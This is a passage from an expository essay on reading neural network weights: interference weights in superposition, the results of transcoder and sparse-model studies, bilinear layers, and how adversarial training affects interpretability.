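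The most direct test of these explanations would reduce the overlaps between features in a trained image network without changing the features themselves, then measure whether fooling the network takes a larger change to the image. A related test would compare two networks that have the same feature, where it overlaps with other features in only one of them. The feature should be fragile only in that network if superposition is responsible, and in both if the fragility comes from the data, as with Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features.

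Changing the width of the hidden layers would be easier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that width does not affect the size of the gradients before training, whereas superposition predicts that a wider network with the same features should be harder to fool. Keeping the features the same would be difficult, since a wider network may learn more of them.

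## Can the connections inside a language model be read from its weights?

When features overlap, a unit that reads one also picks up a little of the others. The connections between features have the same problem, which is easiest to study in language models because the two ends of a connection are often ordinary words.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. To explain its predictions from its weights, we would like a list of connections, such as how much the token "New" raises the score of "York", but the model doesn't store one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a set of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from these numbers and adds to them, and "New" can affect the score of "York" only through them.

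### A product of two matrices

A virtual weight is the effective connection between two features or tokens, found by multiplying the weight matrices that lie between them. Suppose a tiny model has a residual stream of only two numbers and has to learn that "York" follows "New", "Angeles" follows "Los" and "Kong" follows "Hong":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.8\\0&1&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.8\\0&1&0.6\\0.8&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

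Each row of the first matrix is the vector that "New", "Los" or "Hong" adds to the residual stream. Each column of the second contains the weights that turn the residual stream into a score for "York", "Angeles" or "Kong". The product contains all nine virtual weights.

The largest number in each row is for the correct continuation, so the model gets all three right. But "Hong" also raises the score of "York" by 0.8, even if "Hong York" never occurs in the training text. To set that number to zero, training would have to move one of the directions, which would change other entries too. No two matrices of these sizes can give 1 for the three correct continuations and 0 for the rest.

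The 0.8 is an interference weight, a virtual weight that exists because features share dimensions and that doesn't help the model's performance and may harm it. Real models have to fit far more connections through the residual stream. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions has 16.8 million direct connections from one token to the next, but only 2.1 million weights to set them.

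The same calculation works for learned features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a transcoder, a helper network that imitates some of a model's layers with features of which only a few are active at a time. The virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s$ is what feature s adds to the residual stream before t reads it, and $e_t$ is the list of weights with which t reads it. If s has an activation of $a_s$, it adds $a_sV_{st}$ to t's weighted sum. Shi and colleagues warn that this number describes the helper network, so it describes the model only as far as the imitation is accurate. It also doesn't show that s makes t fire, since the sum may stay below t's threshold.

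### Toy networks with known connections

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference in networks whose real connections they knew. They started with Elhage and colleagues' small networks, which compress a list of feature values and then rebuild it. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, such a network has 10,000 virtual weights between the original and rebuilt features. It needs only the 100 that connect each feature to its own rebuilt version.

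They trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the two, weight by weight. The 100 real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because the results then matched what researchers had seen in a language model. With full training, the real connections agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

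Retraining is therefore one way to recognise interference, though it takes a lot of computation for a large model. Ignoring the smaller weights would also work in this network, but Olah and colleagues knew that it fails in practice. In an earlier one-layer language model, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had real and interference weights of similar sizes.

Their second network reproduces this problem. It has 128 input features and 128 outputs, and each output is the ReLU of a weighted sum of a few inputs. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and gave each possible connection within a block a 10% chance of being real, with a random strength between 0 and 1. About 205 of the 16,384 connections were therefore real, and the network had to learn them through 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so any cut-off would discard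 some real connections or keep some interference. However, when they trained to convergence, they found no set-up that kept all the behaviour they wanted.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the second experiment, but they reproduced its behaviour reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features. They then trained a ranking of the virtual weights by how much the network depends on them, which identified the real connections far better than ranking by size. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the interference had been raising the loss.

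Olah and colleagues doubt that every observed weight can be split into a real part plus some interference. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each feature contributed its own weight of 2, the total would be 4, and both features would come out twice as strong as they should.

Olah and colleagues call their note "very preliminary". They mention but don't test the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. The hypothesis is plausible because these weights are part of the model's computation, even if they rarely affect how it processes ordinary text. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce.

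Even so, Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that people who check a model's alignment can ignore interference weights, though they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. I think that depends on whether the check has to cover inputs chosen by an attacker. If it does, ignoring these weights is as risky as ignoring the faint weights of the cross unit.

### A language model written out in full

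The toy networks don't show whether large interference weights occur in a model trained on text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for them in a one-layer transformer that they trained on English text and computer code. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers.

They replaced its one layer of ReLU units with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and multiplied out every connection. The rest of the layer is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens through four separate "heads". The result computes exactly the same predictions as the original model but has about 331 million virtual weights. These are the numbers for each kind of connection, worked out from the sizes of the matrices:

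| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → score of the next token | 21.0 |
| Current token or position → feature | 21.0 |
| Feature → score of the next token | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position → score, through attention | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position → feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions → strength of attention between them | 104.9 |

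To find the interference among the weights, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how far the weight moves the model's output probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the loss falls without it.

The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the trained model's loss was 3.38. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 1% of its value, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

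For a weight w that feeds directly into a token's score, effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where s is the activation at the start of the connection, p is the probability that the model gives to the token at the end, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the text. A large weight has almost no effect if p is close to zero whenever s is active.

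Suppose the token "IN" has two weights of 2, one to a continuation with a probability of 10% and one to a continuation with a probability of 0.01%. Each time "IN" appears, the formula gives an effect of 0.18 nats for the first weight and 0.0002 nats for the second, so the first has 900 times the effect of the second even though they are the same size.

Helpfulness also depends on how often the continuation is correct. For the same kind of weight, it is exactly

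$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,c\big]$$

where c is 1 when the token at the end of the connection is the correct one and 0 otherwise. If the 10% continuation really does follow "IN" 10% of the time, removing its weight raises the loss by about 0.11 nats per "IN". If a continuation never follows "IN", then c is always 0, and a positive weight to it can only do harm.

### "IN" and "utions"

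Turner and colleagues studied a language model that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" has to follow "IN". But they found that the model's largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

If training could adjust this weight separately, every adjustment would push it down, so it would not become large. Turner and colleagues therefore attribute its size to the narrow residual stream. The weight of 0.8 from "Hong" to "York" arises in the same way.

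The weight has little effect, because other contributions lower the score of "utions" again. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" was no longer near the top. Capital letters that plausibly follow "IN" ranked highest, with "T" first and "E" second.

The sizes of the weights help little with this sorting. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the highest.

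Large weights aren't always misleading. One of the transcoder's features, for example, responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to tokens that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as "European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness changes almost nothing.

Sorting by effectiveness helps only partly in a third case, a feature for the ends of words, mostly French ones. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful, and sorting moves them down the list. But some of the feature's most harmful weights are also quite effective, so they stay near the top among helpful ones.

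The weights into a feature can be just as confusing. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights have little overall effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The same problem arises with Haufe and colleagues' sensors, where a weight that cancels something else looks like a response in its own right.

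The feature depends on both attention and negative weights. Attention provides evidence that the surrounding text is code, about equally for spaces and line breaks. Strong negative weights from spaces keep the feature off for them, so it fires only on line breaks.

### How much can one remove?

In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six kinds of connection, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. The moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective made almost no difference. Within each kind, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

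Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with those that had the least effect on the output. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more. So most virtual weights in this model are close to useless, and measuring each weight's effect on the output shows which ones.

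The remaining 30% amounts to 99 million weights. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight was impractical, so the researchers estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. Nearly half were helpful on average, but about half would appear helpful by chance even if none had any effect. When the researchers counted only statistically significant cases, tens of percent of the sample were still helpful, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. A one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters therefore has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

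Most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They estimate that 13.6% of the weights, or 45 million, account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect.

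In the same sample, the total harm from harmful weights was only about a thirteenth of the total help from helpful ones. Most of the interference in this model therefore makes the list of connections harder to read but barely affects the predictions, and only a small part of it noticeably worsens them.

Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not make the list much shorter. They blame the choice of tokens and features as the units, and suggest that the computation might look simpler in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech. Another approach is to train a model with few nonzero weights from the start. This makes the model easier to interpret but less capable, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

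The results come from one very small model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training changed the interference weights in the toy networks, so it might have changed them here too. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things. That problem doesn't affect the "utions" case, because both ends of that connection are tokens.

### Larger models

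Ameisen and colleagues found similar problems in an 18-layer model. One of its features promotes names of games, but many of that feature's largest virtual weights connect it to features with no obvious relation to games.

They tried to filter out the interference by weighting each connection by how strongly its two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

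This removed many unrelated features from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, such as one for ultimate frisbee. But it also gave high values to connections with extremely small virtual weights, because the features they connect are often active together. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the features' activity, and only partly on the weights.

The raw weights were much easier to read when the researchers looked at a single task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features that detect a number ending in 6 or 9 feed a feature for "6 plus 9", which raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Restricting the features to one task leaves out most pairs that never occur together.

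In "Circuit Insights", Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare two features of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. Both features activate on the word "all". For the layer 18 feature, the tokens with the strongest weights are "All", "all" and "ALL", as its behaviour would suggest. For the layer 20 feature, they are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.

The layer-20 feature has a very strong connection from the layer-18 feature. On the prompt "The team completed all", that connection provided almost as much of the layer-20 feature's input as the word "all" itself. A person who looked only at the strongest tokens would get nonsense, but would get the right answer by following this connection back one step in the weights.

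Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens follows both routes and checks each suggested word by running the model on that word alone. This check can reject connections that may be real. For example, one feature fires on Python code that draws charts, and it has a strong connection from a feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted". The connection looks right, but neither word activates the chart feature by itself. The connection may depend on surrounding words, but the weights don't show whether it does.

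At least one word passed this test for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context in a way that no single word can capture, so interference isn't necessarily the reason no word passed. Descriptions based on strongly activating examples were also poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

### Small weights ignored, large weights trusted

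A weight's size can make it seem more or less important than it is, because its effect depends on what else is in the input. The cross unit's faint weights can together activate the unit without the cross. The largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", but it hardly matters because "utions" is never a likely continuation when "IN" is the current token.

Larger weights can even matter less than smaller ones. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. When a feature in one group is active, the network should output zero for every feature in the other. A ReLU outputs zero however negative its input is, so huge negative weights between the groups don't hurt the network's performance. Tanay and colleagues'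 tilted classifiers likewise had large weights along directions where natural images hardly vary.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can even help when features often occur together, because a network can arrange them so that each one's interference adds to the correct reading of the others. Suppose a model has overlapping features for "beach" and "sea". The overlap makes both easier to read in text where the two usually appear together, but it causes errors in text about deserts by the sea or beaches on lakes.

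Turner and colleagues' measurements have the same limit, because they describe each weight's effect on text like the training data. On such text, the weight from "IN" to "utions" does only a little damage because other contributions lower the score of "utions". On an unusual prompt without those contributions, the weight would still raise that score by the same amount.

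## What makes weights a better guide to behaviour?

A summary of a unit's weights is misleading when the weights it leaves out have a large combined effect, as the cross unit's faint weights do. Ranking weights by their measured effect, as Turner and colleagues did, gives a better summary, but only for text like the training data. Another approach is to change the network so that a summary leaves less out.

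### Training against the attack

For a linear classifier, adversarial training has an exact formula. Let the two classes be y = +1 and y = −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average of ζ(−margin), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The worst change within a max-norm budget lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

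$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective, although their printed version has a sign error for one of the two classes. They compared it with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, outside ζ.

The difference between adversarial training and an L1 penalty matters for images that the classifier already gets right. The 10,000-pixel unit has absolute weights that add up to 100, so an ε of 0.02 lowers every margin by 2. For an image with a margin of 1, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31. For an image with a margin of 10, it rises by only 0.0003. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 adds 2 to the loss in both cases. Adversarial training therefore mostly stops shrinking the weights once the margins are large, while the L1 penalty keeps shrinking them.

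Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training gives no weight to weakly correlated pixels. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that a pixel's weight ends up at zero if the pixel's average brightness differs between the two classes by less than 2ε. (The averages count each image in proportion to p, the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer under attack.) An attacker can close such a gap by shifting the pixel by ε in opposite directions in the two classes. With ε at 0.25, the gap has to be at least half the range from black to white, so only pixels that usually contain ink in one digit and not in the other keep their weights. The first weights removed are the many faint ones that make a template misleading.

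An L1 penalty with coefficient c also removes weights, but its threshold is 2c divided by the average of p on unaltered images, so it rises as the classifier improves. Once that average is 1%, a coefficient of 0.0025 has the same threshold as adversarial training with ε at 0.25. This may help explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε at 0.25 worked well for a deeper network, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong. With that penalty, the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Their own explanation is that the L1 penalty overestimates what an attacker can do, because a single change to the image can't usually match the weights of every class or every hidden unit at once.

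Adversarial training cut that maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on unaltered test digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. The network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it misclassified an FGSM example. Goodfellow and colleagues described the new weights as "significantly more localized and interpretable", which fits the calculation for logistic regression. They based this description on two pictures of the weights, and did not test whether the pictures predicted the network's behaviour.

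### Are robust models easier to understand?

Later evidence is mixed. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), people often find the features of adversarially trained image classifiers easier to interpret, but this does not hold for other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks in a design that separates the part that switches units on from the rest. In the adversarially trained networks, each class activated a separate set of units, so an attack could not easily switch on another class's units.

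Elimadi's work on toy networks left open whether adversarial training makes real models easier to interpret. Elimadi (2026) then tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi trained two copies of the model further on the same billion tokens, one of them under attacks that slightly changed the numbers representing each token. Both copies remained over 99% accurate at identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

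On this task, 1,196 sparse autoencoder features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi also looked for each model's circuit, the part of the network that does the task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and layers of ordinary units. Elimadi kept the most important connections, gave the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.

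| Share of the preference recovered | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

These counts are coarse, because each circuit Elimadi tried was about twice the size of the one before. But the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models and with a different training text. Robust training gave no benefit at 85%. The ordinary model needs about half of all its connections to reach 95%, which suggests that many weak connections produce the last part of its behaviour. If so, adversarial training helps with the part that a short summary leaves out.

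The trade-off was that the robust model did worse at another task, continuing a phrase such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The probability it gave to valid years minus that for invalid ones was 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model. Elimadi also found the circuits by running the models on prompts. Each connection joins whole components with thousands of weights, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could read those weights.

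### Fewer connections

A more direct remedy is to give each unit fewer inputs. Suppose a unit has k nonzero weights whose squares add up to 1. Their absolute values then add up to at most √k, which they reach when all the weights are the same size. A max-norm attack can therefore move the unit's weighted sum by at most

$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{k}$$

When ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.1 for 25 inputs and 2 for 10,000. A person can also read all 25 weights, so none need to be left out.

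The bound limits an attack's effect on a unit but doesn't measure how much signal the unit receives. If the evidence is spread thinly over 10,000 inputs, a unit that reads only 25 of them loses most of it. The bound also applies to only one unit at a time. In a network where every unit has 25 inputs and weights of length 1, the limit grows fivefold with each layer, to 0.5 after two layers and 2.5 after three. A unit in the third layer can depend on 15,625 pixels. Such a network may still be easy to fool, even though each of its units is easy to read.

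Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code in this way. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

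One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another outputs a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, and its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a person could inspect all of them. A circuit for counting brackets is harder to inspect, because its parts have 283 connections, and related parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

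One of these models was the sparse one in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for far more single weights than in Pythia-70m. Those two models differ in much more than sparsity, so the researchers also compared a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same architecture and training text. They found reliable rules for 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights and 1.5% of the ordinary model's. One unit in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter specifically for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that such rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

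Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. They have begun to train sparse models that imitate an existing ordinary model layer by layer, but those results are preliminary.

### Small circuits that are wrong

Sparse weights are easier to read, but researchers still summarise them as circuits, and a circuit can misrepresent the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, which also looked sensible. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The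 search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori points out that two rules work here: matching the pronoun to the first name, or picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The rules always give the same answer when the two people have different genders, as the people in every sentence used for the search did. When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule, yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used only that rule.

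Some nodes even changed meaning. One was positive for men's names in the full model and negative for women's names in the circuit. Such a circuit can work because the search deletes most of the network and can select deletions whose effects happen to cancel. As with the cross unit, the problem is that the parts left out still affect the full model.

Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori's searches also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, however, Drori's circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" grew to about 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test, in which the researcher names the nodes that matter and an adversary deletes whichever of the others do the most damage. If the circuit is right, no choice of deletions should do much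 damage. The commenter added that the adversary needs some restrictions, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

### Layers built to be read

Pearce and colleagues kept all the weights but replaced the nonlinearity. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Without a ReLU, there are no thresholds to cross, so one formula covers every input. For any output of the layer, such as the score for the digit 5, the formula is

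$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Here the matrix Q comes from the weights alone. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly its pattern counts for or against the output. For example, a hidden unit that multiplies $x_1 + x_2$ by $x_1 - x_2$ computes $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Its patterns are the two separate inputs, with $x_1$ counting for the output and $x_2$ against it. Squaring gives an image and its negative the same effect, which suited the puzzle about a handwritten 1 and its negative.

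In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 patterns for each digit had much weight. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns respond to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The strongest patterns were also similar across training runs, with a match of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. This is some evidence that they are not interference, because interference weights typically change from one run to the next.

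A reader can also bound the error from leaving out the other patterns. The error is at most the largest $|\lambda_i|$ among them times the squared length of the input. If that largest value is 0.01 and the input has length 10, the error is at most 1, even if an attacker chose the input.

Pearce and colleagues then used the weights to predict how to fool the classifier. They wanted a mask, an image that would strongly activate one pattern for the digit 3 when added to an image of any digit. Adding the pattern itself would also activate other digits' patterns that overlap with it, so they took ten of the strongest patterns and calculated a mask that matches the chosen one and is at right angles to the other nine.

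For example, if the two patterns are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the mask for the first is (1, −1.33). This mask does not activate the second pattern, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 ≈ 0. The first pattern has a zero for the second input, but its mask changes that input more than the first one. In the digit classifier, the mask did not look like a 3, although the pattern did.

The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the classifier more often labelled images as "3", even though it had been trained on noisy images. Pearce and colleagues had built the masks without any training and without running the network. In a classifier trained without noise, the patterns put weight on pixels near the edge of the image that almost never contain ink, and a mask confined to those pixels also caused misclassifications. A reader could see this weakness in a picture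 of the weights, as with Tanay and colleagues' tilted classifiers.

This is the best demonstration so far that people can use a network's weights to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But they had to calculate the prediction from the weights. Someone who had seen only the readable pattern would have expected the attack to look like a 3.

Language models are harder to interpret from their weights. In a small language model with six bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that activates on negations such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". The weights show that it needs two kinds of input together: a feature for the negation, and a feature that would otherwise make a negative word such as "bad" more likely to come next. An approximation using only two patterns had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, though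 they chose this example because it was clear. In larger models, two patterns gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, but only on text where the feature was active. The match was generally worse for inactive features, so the patterns are less reliable for predicting when a feature will be inactive.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual kind. They reached the same loss for the same training time, and did slightly worse for the same amount of data. But the method can't be applied to existing models with other nonlinearities, and it explains only one layer at a time. In deep models, it also needs features from a sparse autoencoder, which must be trained on data.

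### Turning a reading into a test

A reading of a unit's weights, in any architecture, is only useful if it predicts something that could turn out to be false. One strict way to test a reading is to build the unit it describes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied units that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, and worked out from the weights how earlier units for lines and edges combine into them. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to match this account. On artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the hand-built units responded much like the real ones, though they handled colours and textures less well.

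A hand-built copy can also pass a test despite lacking most of the original's weights. A copy of the cross unit with 100 weights of 0.07 and zeros elsewhere would respond to every white cross on a grey background exactly as the original does, so testing it on artificial crosses would never reveal that the 9,900 faint weights are missing.

To find them, someone has to try inputs that should have no effect if the reading is right, and random ones aren't enough. Moving each background pixel up or down by 0.1 at random typically shifts the original unit's sum by 0.07, which seems to confirm the reading. A search that leaves the cross alone and adjusts the background to raise the output would find the shift of 6.93. For a deeper unit, the gradient could guide the same search.

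Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit led to two predictions of this kind. The circuit determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. One part detects opening brackets, an attention head averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two brackets in eight tokens average 0.25, but two in 80 average only 0.025, so a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close two brackets after a simple list. Both predictions were correct, and long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

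Recent methods that read only weights often use weaker checks. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied the attention heads of the image-and-text model CLIP. They split each head's weights into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to. They then described each writing direction as a sum of CLIP's own representations of a few phrases. For one direction, the phrases included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

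They checked these labels in several ways:

- They measured how closely the phrases added up to the direction. Even 50 phrases did not reproduce every direction perfectly.
- A language model rated how well the phrases fitted together. This says little about whether a label is right, because the method already favours phrases with similar meanings.
- They replaced the directions in the last layer with the sums of phrases, and CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.
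- They collected the images that best matched each direction from a set of 12 million, and a model judged that the images fitted the labels. This covers only the strongest matches.
- They edited the weights according to the labels and measured the effect.

The edits are the best evidence, because wrong labels would probably have made them fail. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, Gentile and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy for the worst-affected group from 47.9% to 70.6% by removing the directions labelled as backgrounds. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%. An earlier method that needs a large set of images reached 68.0%. Other edits had smaller effects. Removing directions labelled as unsafe content raised the rate at which CLIP returned safe images for unsafe text queries only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

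Gentile and colleagues also note that a direction's effect depends on what the head reads and where it attends, and the label for a writing direction describes neither. Their checks don't include a search for an image that contains nothing red but still makes the head write strongly along its "red" direction.
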